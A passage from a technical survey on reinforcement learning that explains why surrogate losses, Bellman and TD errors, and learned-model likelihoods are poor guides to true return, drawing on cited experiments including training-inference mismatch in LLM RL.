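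Ilyas and colleagues next tested the value network, which supplies the baseline. It fitted its training targets well, even on held-out data. But those targets depend partly on the network's earlier predictions, and its estimates on held-out data missed the true returns by about 50%. A much better baseline, fitted to five million pairs, made the gradient far less noisy. At 2,000 pairs, the ordinary value network reduced the noise only slightly compared with no baseline. Yet agents trained without a baseline ended with almost ten times less reward.

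Finally, they plotted the surrogate and the true reward while moving the policy's parameters along an update direction and a random one. Early in training, the two surfaces roughly matched. Later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With far larger samples, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much more closely, so sampling noise explains much of the mismatch. PPO's update still lowered the reward with the larger samples, which suggests that the objective itself caused the mismatch.

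Optimising the measured reward directly would also have been difficult. The reward surface looked smooth when estimated from many samples, but with the usual number it was so jagged that good and bad parameters were indistinguishable.

The agents still kept improving, and Ilyas and colleagues do not claim to know why. One partial explanation is that errors partly cancel over many updates. Suppose that each update has length 1 and a cosine similarity of just 0.1 with the true gradient, and that the errors are independent. Over 100 updates, the components along the gradient add up to 10, while the errors combine to about 9.9, so the total movement has a similarity of about 0.7. This estimate is optimistic because the true gradient turns as the policy changes, but it shows how training can work when hardly any single update is reliable. The landscape plots also show individual updates at selected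 moments, and return can rise on average despite a few bad steps. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against using the surrogate to measure progress, but much weaker evidence against using it for training.

### When generation and training software disagree

This problem takes a new form in reinforcement learning for language models, which usually runs the same model in two programs. An inference engine generates the answers quickly, and a trainer computes the gradients. The programs round numbers differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token. The engine may also have older weights, because it keeps generating answers while the trainer updates the model. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) points out that, for both reasons, training that is nominally on-policy is often off-policy in practice.

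Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the probability ratio of a token into two factors:

(trainer's old probability / engine's old probability) × (trainer's new probability / trainer's old probability)

The first factor measures the numerical discrepancy and the second measures staleness. PPO's clip normally acts on the second. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) therefore treats the discrepancy as infrastructure noise that ordinary clipping cannot address.

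To correct for the mismatch exactly, the trainer would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in an answer. Most methods instead correct each token separately, which Zheng and colleagues show is again correct only to first order. If every ratio is 1.001, the product over 1,000 tokens is about 2.7 and the first-order approximation is 2. Over 10,000 tokens, the product is about 22,000 and the approximation is 11. The state here is the text written so far, so correcting each token separately keeps the old distribution of states, just as the surrogate does in robotics.

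Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested this on mathematics problems with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Such a model uses only a few of its sub-networks, or experts, for each token, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones it selects. They ran the engine at lower precision than the trainer to make the test harder. With one update per batch, a plain policy gradient with token-level correction was the most stable method. Without the correction, training quickly collapsed. When they split each batch across two or more updates, they also needed clipping and routing replay, which makes the trainer reuse the experts chosen earlier.

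Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, traced much of the numerical discrepancy to BF16, the standard 16-bit number format. The next number after 1 that can be represented is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.0010 in the older FP16 format. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers roughly 24 times smaller.

They also designed a test that a sound algorithm should pass. They selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so that training accuracy could approach 100%. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before collapsing. A token-level correction raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but those runs also collapsed. A correction for whole answers remained stable and reached 95%, though it learned slowly. In FP16, a simple policy gradient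 reached 99%. The mismatch grew before the runs collapsed, so it may be a useful warning sign.

Qi and colleagues also point out that training improves the policy as the trainer computes it, but users receive answers from the inference engine. Correcting the gradient cannot close this gap. On a set of competition problems from 2024, the corrected BF16 model scored 34% and the FP16 model 39%. They concede that FP16 has a narrower range and could cause overflows in very large models. Developers who want generation to use even less compute may also move to 8-bit formats, which would bring the discrepancy back.

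### Choosing a correction

Weighting each token by its exact ratio removes the bias in its probability but can add a lot of noise. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a token's odds differ between the two programs. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, the odds differed by a factor that averaged 7, but a few extreme tokens raised the average of its square to 9.2 million. Their upper bound on the error of an exactly corrected gradient was more than twenty times their upper bound on the noise of an uncorrected one.

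Most methods therefore cap the ratio at a fixed value. Yu and colleagues argue that this treats tokens unequally. If the odds differ by a factor of 11, the ratio is 6 for a token with probability 0.5 but only 1.1 for a token with probability 0.99. A fixed cap of 2 would apply to the first ratio but not the second. Their method lowers the cap as the probability rises, and it had the best average score over five mathematics benchmarks on each of three models.

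The right correction also depends on the cause of the mismatch. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained small models on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps. In some runs the engine used 8-bit numbers, and in others it kept its initial weights throughout. They compared importance sampling, which weights tokens by a capped ratio, with score centering. The baseline relies on the average of ∇ ln π being zero over the policy's own actions. This average isn't zero over another policy's actions, so even a constant advantage would shift the parameters on average. Score centering subtracts it. The table gives the final test accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model that started at 8.2%.

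| Correction | 8-bit engine | Engine with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| On-policy training, for comparison | 46.5% | 46.5% |

The numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 nats per token during training, so a fixed correction was enough. But staleness grew by two orders of magnitude. Li and colleagues attribute this growth to a feedback loop, in which an outdated sample biases the update, the update moves the policy further from the engine's weights, and the next sample is even more outdated.

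Importance sampling can interrupt the loop only while the ratios stay close to 1. The effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the average squared ratio, is a useful way to track this. If half the tokens have a ratio of 0 and the other half a ratio of 2, it is one half, as though half the batch were missing. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effective sample size fell below one half at step 11, the same step at which training with importance sampling began to drift from on-policy training. By step 30, it had diverged from an on-policy run 152 times as much as two independent on-policy runs diverged from each other.

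Li and colleagues therefore copy the current weights to the engine whenever the effective sample size drops below one half. On the larger model, this prevented collapses that clipping alone did not prevent. Those collapses had not shown up in a KL divergence computed on text the engine generated with outdated weights.

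## Bellman error and the accuracy of value functions

Another large family of methods trains a network whose output Q(s, a) estimates the discounted return that follows action a in state s, then picks the action with the highest estimate. The training loss is an ordinary regression loss, except that the labels are computed partly from the network's own predictions. The loss therefore measures how well the predictions agree with one another rather than how accurate they are.

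### Bootstrapping and moving targets

The simplest way to get labels is to run the policy to the end of a rollout and add up the discounted rewards. These labels, called Monte Carlo estimates, are correct on average, but they include all the randomness of a rollout and describe only the policy that collected the data.

Most methods instead use bootstrapping, which relies on the Bellman equation. If Q^π is the true value function of a policy π, then

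Q^π(s, a) = average of r + γQ^π(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's next action. The program doesn't know the true value of the next step, so it uses the network's current estimate. Suppose the network estimates 10 for the present step and 8 for the next, and the reward is 1. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 7.92 = 8.92. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is 10 − 8.92 = 1.08. The Bellman error is the average of the TD error over everything that could happen next, so the two are equal when nothing is random.

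*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the loss in supervised learning as a fixed function. With bootstrapping, each gradient step can change the target as well as the prediction, so the loss function can change during training.

Direct minimisation of the Bellman error, also known as Bellman residual minimisation, lets the gradient change both the prediction and the target. If the prediction were 10 and the target 8, it would lower the 10 and raise the 8 by almost the same amount, even if the 8 was already correct. Fitted Q-evaluation computes the targets with a frozen copy of the network, which it refreshes from time to time, so the gradient changes only the 10. Deep Q-networks (DQN) also use a frozen copy.

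Freezing the target turns each round into ordinary regression, but a loss of zero in one round is little evidence that the value estimate is accurate. Suppose an environment has a single state that earns 1 per step forever, with a discount factor of 0.99, so its true value is 100. If the network starts with an estimate of 0, the first target is 1 and the second is 1.99. If it fits every target exactly, the loss reaches zero in each round, but after 100 rounds the estimate is only about 63, which is still wrong by 37. When the program refreshes the frozen copy, the TD error rises to 0.37, only 1% of the value error.

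### Why a large value error can give a small Bellman error

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, explain where that 1% comes from. Write Δ(s, a) for the value error, which is the estimate minus the true value, and replace every Q in the definition of the Bellman error with Q^π + Δ. The true values cancel because they satisfy the Bellman equation. This leaves

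Bellman error(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ × average of Δ(s′, a′)

The Bellman error is therefore the value error minus the discounted value error at the next step. If the two value errors have the same sign, they mostly cancel. The table shows three examples with γ = 0.99.

| Error in the estimates | Average size of value error | Average size of Bellman error |
|---|---|---|
| +1 everywhere | 1 | 0.01 |
| +1 or −1 at random | 1 | 1 |
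| +100 everywhere | 100 | 1 |

In the second row, the Bellman error is 0.01 when two successive errors have the same sign and 1.99 when they have opposite signs, which averages to 1. The last two networks have the same average Bellman error, although one is a hundred times less accurate than the other.

Value error can also be calculated from Bellman error. At any step, it equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average Bellman error over the states and actions the policy goes on to visit. This average depends on the sign of each error, which a loss discards by squaring. So if γ = 0.99 and the average size of the Bellman error is 1 on the policy's own data, the average size of the value error could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

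Errors of the same sign are likely in practice, because successive states are often similar inputs to a network and bootstrapping copies an error from one state to the state before it. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on a single 1,000-step rollout of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with no relevant data missing. Direct minimisation had an average Bellman error of 0.41 and a value error of 23.39. Fitted evaluation had 0.76 and 8.89, and Monte Carlo regression had 2.76 and 2.75. The methods with lower Bellman errors had higher value errors. This doesn't always happen, since on Ant, a four-legged robot, Monte Carlo regression had the lowest error on both measures.

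### Zero Bellman error with missing data

Cancellation is a measurement gap, since it occurs even with data on every state and action. Incomplete data create a data gap as well.

Suppose state 0 always leads to state 1, every reward is 0, and the discount factor is 0.99, so all true values are 0. The dataset contains the step from state 0 to state 1, but nothing about what happens afterwards. If a network assigns 99 to state 0 and 100 to state 1, the Bellman error on the dataset is 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0, but the value error in state 0 is 99. The Bellman error is 0 for any estimate of state 0, provided the estimate for state 1 is 1/0.99 times as large. Conversely, if the network assigns 0 to state 0 and −100 to state 1, its estimate for state 0 is correct but the Bellman error is 99.

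Off-policy data nearly always have such holes when actions are continuous. The target uses the value of the action that the evaluated policy would take next, and the dataset is unlikely to include exactly that action. Direct minimisation of the Bellman error can then set the missing value to whatever makes the loss small. Fitted evaluation can't adjust its targets this way, but it needs the network to estimate values reasonably well for actions missing from the data. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a round of fitted evaluation that matches its targets exactly reduces the largest value error in the dataset if the discounted errors in those targets are all smaller than that error. They point out that this requires the network to generalise well during training, whereas supervised learning usually needs good generalisation only afterwards.

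### Direct minimisation against fitted evaluation

Fujimoto and colleagues compared the two methods on five simulated robots. The task was always to estimate the values of an expert policy from a million recorded steps. Some datasets came from the expert and others from noisier versions of it. At noise level 0.5, half of the actions were chosen at random and the rest had noise added. The simulator and the expert were deterministic, so the researchers could calculate the Bellman error exactly. They found the true values by resetting the simulator to a recorded state and action and running the expert from there.

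The table gives their results for HalfCheetah. The Bellman errors are mean squares, and the value errors are fractions of the expert's average true value.

| Noise in the data | Direct: Bellman error | Direct: value error | Fitted: Bellman error | Fitted: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1,219.08 | 0.18 |
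| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

At noise 0.5, fitted evaluation had a Bellman error 1,600 times that of direct minimisation but half the value error. As the noise increased from 0.1 to 0.5, direct minimisation's Bellman error fell by more than 95% while its value error rose. On every noisy dataset for all five robots, fitted evaluation had a higher Bellman error but a lower value error than direct minimisation.

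The missing actions must account for much of the error in the last row, because cancellation alone can't explain it. The average true value was about 1,382, so direct minimisation was wrong by about 690 on average, with a typical Bellman error of 0.3. The value error was therefore about 2,300 times the Bellman error, whereas with complete on-policy data it can be at most 100 times as large.

The results for fitted evaluation look somewhat better than they should because the averages exclude several HalfCheetah runs that diverged at noise levels 0.1 and 0.2. The divergence shows that a frozen target doesn't guarantee stable training, but it doesn't weaken the case against Bellman error.

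The two errors agree much better when all the value functions are trained by direct minimisation and both errors are measured on the expert's own data. Under these conditions, Fujimoto and colleagues found a correlation between 0.74 and 0.99 on all five robots. For fitted evaluation, it was between 0.72 and 0.81 on four robots but only 0.11 on Humanoid, even after they removed the 30% of results with the highest Bellman errors. A single method probably makes similar mistakes each time, so the cancellation affects its results in similar ways. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that Bellman error is a usable objective for on-policy data but a poor measure for comparing methods.

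The agreement disappeared on data from the expert with noise 0.1. For direct minimisation, the correlations were all negative, from −0.46 to −0.83, so a lower Bellman error went with less accurate values. The loss that fitted evaluation minimises was no better a guide to accuracy than the Bellman error. The advantage of fitted evaluation comes from the way it updates the network.

### Randomness in the environment

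Random environments add a problem that didn't arise with those deterministic robots. A recorded step shows only one of the possible next states, so a program can square the TD error but can't directly calculate the squared Bellman error. On average, the squared TD error equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target. In supervised learning, label noise adds the same amount to every network's loss, but the variance here depends on the network's estimates. Training can therefore lower the loss by making those estimates less varied.

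Suppose a state leads to X or Y with equal probability. X ends the rollout with a reward of 0 and Y ends it with 2, and there is no discounting. The correct values are 1 for the first state, 0 for X and 2 for Y. With these values, the squared TD errors add up to 1 per rollout, all from the first step. If the network instead estimates 0.5 for X and 1.5 for Y, and still 1 for the first state, the total is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Minimising the squared TD error directly therefore leads to the wrong values, however much data is used.

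An environment can also hide part of its state. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) recounts a proof from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook in which two environments produce identical observations and rewards, but a different value function minimises the Bellman error in each. No amount of observed data is therefore enough to identify the function that minimises the Bellman error, though the function with the lowest value error can be identified this way.

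### When a low Bellman error is informative

Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, argue that Bellman error can still identify good policies from logged data if the data cover all the states and actions well, the error is estimated accurately, and some of the candidates have a low error.

Their method removes the target's variance by training a second network to predict the average target, and then compares Q with that prediction. They tested it on four Atari games, with 100 candidate value functions for each dataset, and measured the average return of the five it ranked highest. On a scale where 0% is the worst possible choice of five and 100% is the best, it scored 95% on Pong, 81% on Breakout, 69% on Asterix and 65% on Seaquest, compared with 87%, 64%, 60% and 47% for the ordinary squared TD error. However, it took almost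 a week per Atari dataset on six high-end processors.

These results are compatible with those of Fujimoto and colleagues. An Atari player chooses among a few buttons, so a large dataset can include most of the relevant actions. Covering a robot's continuous movements is much harder. The requirement for a low error also matters. When Zitovsky and colleagues considered only candidates with high Bellman errors in a small test environment, the one with the lowest error had a return of 0.185, while the highest return was 0.953.

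They also prove that the regret of the chosen policy is at most 2/(ψ(1 − γ)²) times the root mean squared Bellman error, where ψ is the least common state-action pair's share of the data. This bound is very loose. With 100 equally common pairs and γ = 0.99, the factor is two million.

### Accurate values and good decisions

Even the true value error is only a stand-in for return, because a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate depends only on how the estimates rank the actions. Suppose two actions have true values of 10 and 9. Estimates of 110 and 109 are both wrong by 100, but they still lead to the better action. Estimates of 9.4 and 9.6 are both wrong by only 0.6, but they reverse the ranking and lower the return by 1.

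Errors shared by successive steps largely cancel in the Bellman error, but they can still change which action the agent chooses if competing actions don't share them. Suppose one action leads to a route where every estimate is 100 too high, and another leads to a route where every estimate is exact. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Bellman error on the first route is only 1 per step, yet the agent will take that route even if the second is worth 90 more.

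Weaver and Baxter (1999) showed in *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* that training can make value estimates more accurate while making decisions worse. In their smallest example, the true values of states A and B are 0.64 and 1.44, so the agent should head for B. The value function has a single weight w and estimates 2w for A and w for B. At w = −10 the estimates are −20 and −10, which are far from the true values, but the estimate for B is still higher. Training moves w to 0.88, which minimizes the squared error. The estimates are then 1.76 and 0.88, so the agent heads for A.

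They found the same effect in backgammon. They took a simple network that had trained for 6,500 games and trained a copy further on the original network's games. To measure value error, they played out each of 2,000 positions 200 times. The copy's share of wins against a standard opponent fell from 0.46 to 0.30, and during part of this decline its value error fell by half. This measurement came from one run, and the decline was temporary in the original self-play training. About half of those runs had such a dip, and nearly all of them eventually won about 80% of their games.

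### Which regression loss to use

Value error does at least limit how bad the decisions can be. Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for a single decision and argue that the ideas extend to longer tasks. The regret is the true value of the best action minus that of the chosen one, which can be split into three parts:

(true value of best − estimate of best) + (estimate of best − estimate of chosen) + (estimate of chosen − true value of chosen)

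The middle part can't be positive, because the agent chose the action with the highest estimate. The regret is therefore at most the sum of the absolute errors on the two actions. In the example with estimates of 9.4 and 9.6, the limit is 1.2 and the actual regret is 1.

Averaging this over states gives a bound in terms of mean absolute error. The usual bound uses the root mean squared error, which is never smaller and can be much larger. Suppose the estimates are exact except in one state out of 10,000, where they are wrong by 0.5. The mean absolute error is 0.00005 and the root mean squared error is 0.005, a hundred times larger. Mistakes in such a rare state can hardly affect the average return, so the mean absolute error is a better guide to how much return could be lost.

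Ayoub and colleagues warn against training on the absolute error, because the prediction that minimises it is the median, and choosing the best action requires the mean. For example, suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, while another always gives 0.3. The first has the higher mean, but its median is 0, so an agent that compared medians would choose the second.

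They recommend log-loss, which is cross-entropy applied to values scaled between 0 and 1. Predicting the mean minimises it, and it keeps the absolute error small when the best policy nearly always succeeds. One of their examples compares it with squared loss on 10,000 samples. A common input always has the label 0.99995, and a rare input has a label of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must choose between the true function, which predicts 0.5 on the rare input, and a wrong one, which predicts 0 there and is 0.0033 too low on the common input. Suppose the rare input appears once, with the label 0. The total squared loss is 0.25 for the true function and only 0.11 for the wrong one, so squared loss selects the wrong function. Log-loss selects the true function, because the wrong one's log-loss is 0.69 lower on the rare sample but about 31 higher across the common ones.

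The experimental evidence is modest. Ayoub and colleagues tested only one environment, in which they trained linear value functions to balance a simulated pendulum using data from random actions. Log-loss gave lower failure rates than squared loss with a simple set of input features. With a richer set, the losses performed similarly, although log-loss learned fastest.

### Reading a temporal-difference loss curve

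*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's reinforcement learning platform, which the company's engineers used to decide when to send notifications. They used the TD loss mainly to check that training was stable. If the loss rises without limit, the update steps are too aggressive, for example because the learning rate is too high or the batches are too small.

A limited rise in the TD loss can be a good sign. Suppose an agent has never found the one reward in a maze, and its network predicts 0 everywhere. The TD loss and the return are then both zero. When the agent first reaches the reward, the loss rises because the network predicted 0 there. The loss also depends on the scale of the values. If returns grow tenfold and the relative errors stay the same, the squared loss grows a hundredfold.

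A falling loss means that the estimates agree better with their targets, but the targets may be wrong. Even perfect estimates have a positive TD loss in a random environment, as in the example with X and Y, so a curve that levels off above zero isn't necessarily a sign of trouble. What the program plots also matters, because an error against a frozen target can be much smaller than one against the network's current estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) adds that, in deep networks, the gap between a prediction and its target does not always equal the difference between successive predictions, although researchers call both "TD error".

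Measuring the TD error on held-out steps can help. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, trained agents with 1, 3, 9 or 20 updates per environment step and tested how well various measures picked the best of the four settings. The setting picked would have an average rank of 1 with a perfect measure and 2.5 with random choice. On a task with a simulated swimming fish, the average rank was 1.36 with held-out TD error and 2.44 with training TD error, which is barely better than chance. Across seven tasks, though, the advantage of held-out TD error was small (1.61 against 1.70).

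Training and held-out TD error can move in opposite directions. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, found that larger batches reduced the training error for networks of every size, but often raised the held-out error for small ones. They then trained a second network only to fit the targets that the first one produced. When the first network was small, the held-out error stayed high even if the second was much larger. Fu and colleagues therefore attribute the high error to poor targets rather than memorisation of the training data.

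Held-out TD error still uses the network's own predictions as labels, so it can't reveal an error that all the estimates share. A more direct check is to run the current policy and compare the predicted values with the discounted returns it gets. If the predictions average 150 and the returns average 100, the values are about 50 too high, even if the Bellman error is only 0.5. Gauci and colleagues compared predictions with logged returns, but found this of limited use because a different policy had usually produced the logs. They considered it more useful to evaluate the actions the new policy would choose, and estimated its return from logged data before releasing it to users. Those estimates can also be wrong, since some rely on a learned model of the reward and others on noisy probability ratios.

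## Learned dynamics models and critics whose errors are exploited

A value network estimates how good an action is without predicting what happens next. Model-based reinforcement learning trains a network, called a dynamics model or world model, to make that prediction. The model takes a state and an action and gives a probability to each possible next state. The agent can then try out actions inside the model, which usually uses fewer resources and carries less risk than trying them in the real environment.

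*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual loop, in which the program collects data, updates the model and then updates the policy. The model's loss is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln M(s′ | s, a) over recorded steps, where M(s′ | s, a) is the probability the model gave to the observed next state s′ after action a in state s. Some programs then train a policy on rollouts simulated by the model. Others plan by running many action sequences through the model, carrying out the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted return, and planning again from the new state.

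### Why a planner finds the errors

The likelihood averages over the recorded data, but the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return. Suppose a robot can take a long route to a goal, which earns 4, or try a shortcut. The shortcut would earn 10 if it were open, but a thin wall blocks it, so trying it earns 0. One recorded step in 10,000 shows the robot bumping into this wall. A model that is perfect everywhere else, but gives the robot a 50% chance of passing through the wall, has an average loss only 0.00007 nats above the minimum. Its planner predicts a return of 5 for the shortcut, so it chooses the shortcut over the long route every time and earns 0.

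Another model predicts the wall correctly but is 0.01 nats worse on every other step, in details that don't affect the choice of route. Its excess loss is more than 100 times as high, yet its planner takes the long route and earns 4.

Even errors that average to zero make the plan with the highest predicted return look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 plans have the same true return, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will exceed the true return by about 3.2 on average. With only ten plans, the figure is 1.5. Searching more plans therefore makes the prediction for the chosen plan less reliable.

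### The simulation lemma

The standard justification for training on prediction accuracy is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them exactly. Let δ be the largest share of next-state probability that the model puts in the wrong place, over all states and actions. Then, for any policy and any starting state,

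|value in the model − true value| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)²

An error of up to ε in the predicted rewards adds ε/(1 − γ) to the bound. The main term contains the square of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 the lemma multiplies the one-step error by 9,900.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the lemma's bound is too pessimistic. In the paper's example, a state earns 1 per step forever, but the model predicts a small chance per step of moving to a state that earns nothing. If that chance is 1% and γ = 0.99, the true value is 100 and the model's value is 50.25. The error is 49.75, while the lemma's bound is 99. At 2% the bound is 198, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 100.

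The usual proof in effect adds 1% of misplaced probability at each step, for a total of 200% after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and predicted state distributions overlap. At least 99% of the overlap survives each step, so after 200 steps the model has misplaced at most 87% of the probability. The resulting bound is 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). It equals the actual error in their example, so no better bound is possible in terms of δ alone.

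The gap is much wider when the bound uses the quantity that training lowers, which in Wei and colleagues' version is the average KL divergence between the real and predicted next-state distributions. In the same example, a divergence of about 0.01 nats per step gives an error bound of about 1,400. The divergence would have to be under 0.00005 nats to bring the bound below 100. This version also adds a penalty for the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data, so the guarantee weakens as the new policy improves on the old one.

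Even a small value error can reverse the ranking of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another in the model but a lower return in the real environment. The paper proves that, with finitely many states and actions and policies that can vary continuously, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or gives them all the same return. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies does not prevent this.

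Many of these reversals may be tiny, so the paper also works out when large ones are impossible. If the model misplaces at most 1% of probability and the horizon is at most 11 steps, the model and the environment cannot rank two policies in opposite orders with gaps of more than 1 unit of return each. At a horizon of 100 steps, the guarantee rules out only reversals of about 50 units or more.

### Likelihood and reward in Lambert's experiments

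Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The model is trained to maximise the likelihood of one-step predictions, but the controller uses it to maximise reward. The researchers trained 1,000 models of cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of the HalfCheetah runner. They ran a planner with each model for ten trials and compared its average reward with the model's likelihood on several datasets.

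Models that assigned higher likelihood to data from expert runs tended to yield more reward, though with a lot of scatter. For data that covered the whole state space, likelihood and reward showed no clear relationship, partly because a model's accuracy in states the controller never visits cannot affect the reward.

They also tested cartpole models repeatedly during training. For models that predict a probability distribution, reward peaked and later declined, while the loss on held-out data was still slowly improving after 500 epochs. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would therefore have selected a worse model than stopping earlier.

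Lambert and colleagues deliberately attacked a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, changing only its last layer, which held about 1% of the parameters. A search algorithm looked for changes that lowered the reward, with a large penalty for any drop in likelihood on held-out data from the controller's own runs. Reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood slightly improved. The original and altered models led to similar plans except at one moment, when a small difference in their predictions changed the outcome.

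The attack shows that a model can assign high likelihood to even the most relevant data and still produce a bad controller. It does not show how often such models arise by accident, because ordinary training does not search for bad controllers.

### Critics with the same weakness

Actor-critic methods for continuous actions often exploit errors in a learned value function in much the same way. An actor network outputs an action π(s) for each state, and a critic network estimates the action's value Q(s, a) and learns by bootstrapping. The actor's loss is the average of −Q(s, π(s)) over recorded states, so each update moves the action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

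Unlike the policy-gradient loss, the actor's loss here is an estimate of return with its sign reversed. It can fall because the policy has improved or because the actor has found an action that the critic overestimates, and the loss curve looks like progress in both cases. In the second case, the critic's next targets include the overestimate, and bootstrapping passes it back to earlier states.

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) measured overestimation by the critic in DDPG, a widely used actor-critic method. During training on Hopper and Walker2d, the paper compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the discounted returns from 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The estimates were clearly too high on both tasks.

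Another of their tests suggests that the interaction between the actor and the critic makes the critic's estimates diverge. When the policy stayed fixed on Hopper, the estimates converged to similar values whether the critic's target network changed slowly or quickly. When the actor was learning from the critic at the same time, a fast-changing target network made the estimates diverge.

Their method, TD3, makes three changes. It trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target. It updates the actor once for every two critic updates, so that the critics' errors can shrink between actor updates. It also adds a little noise to the action in the target, so that a narrow peak in the critics' estimates has less influence. The table shows the average return near the end of a million steps, over ten runs, when they removed each change.

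| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the lower of two estimates | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without noise in the target | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |

Using the lower of the two critics' estimates raised the return on Ant almost fivefold but did not help on HalfCheetah. It also biases the estimates downward. If the critics have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the lower estimate is about 0.56 too low on average. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this far preferable to overestimation, because the actor avoids actions with low estimates and so does not spread the error. However, the actor may also avoid a good action that one critic underestimates.

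An actor can fail to find the best action even when its critic is accurate. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, show that an actor can get stuck at a local peak in the critic's estimates when a much better action lies elsewhere. They train several actors and use the proposed action with the highest estimate. This finds better actions when the estimates are accurate, but it also favours actions whose values are overestimated.

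### Exact gradients through a long simulation

With a smooth simulator, a program can follow the gradient of the whole rollout without a critic. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) show in *Gradients are Not All You Need* that this gradient can be exactly correct and still useless. By the chain rule, the effect of an early action on a late state is a product with one factor per step. If each step magnifies a small change by 10%, 200 steps magnify it about 190 million times. On the Ant robot, the variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the length of the rollout, even though the average loss was a smooth function of the parameters. Averaging helps only slowly, since 100 times as many samples reduce the noise tenfold.

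Collisions can also make the average of the sample gradients differ from the gradient of the average reward. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, give the example of a reward that is 1 when θ + w is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, where w is random noise. When w has a standard deviation of 1, the average reward has a slope of about 0.40 at θ = 0, but the gradient of every sample is zero.

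Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the gradient correct on average, but the estimate from any one batch may still be wrong. Suppose the slope is 1,000 on one sample in a thousand and 0 on the rest. The true average is 1, yet about 90% of batches of 100 samples contain only zeros. Those batches give an estimate of 0, and their samples show no variation that would reveal the error. The REINFORCE gradient is correct on average with either the jump or the ramp, though it is often noisier.

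### Changing what the model learns

One remedy for objective mismatch is to give more weight to the data that matter for the task. Lambert and colleagues reduced the weight of each cartpole example exponentially with its distance from an expert's trajectory. This improved planning when there were few training examples, but results varied more with larger datasets. Models trained only on points very close to the expert's path did badly because they failed after small deviations. The method also requires an expert trajectory, and anyone who has one may not need to learn the task from scratch.

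Value-equivalent methods, the most common kind in Wei and colleagues' review of 46 papers on objective mismatch, train the model to preserve values instead of states. The model needs to predict the correct average value of the next state, but it can get the state itself wrong. Suppose the next state is always X, which is worth 10, but the model predicts Y, worth 0, or Z, worth 20, with equal probability. Its likelihood is as bad as possible because it gives X a probability of zero, but the average value is still 10, so the planner makes the right decision.

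The weakness is that training must rely on estimates because the true values are unknown. If the program later lowers its estimate for Z to 12, the same model will predict an average of 6 instead of 10. A new reward function would cause the same problem, which weakens one of the main reasons to learn a model, that it can be reused for other tasks.

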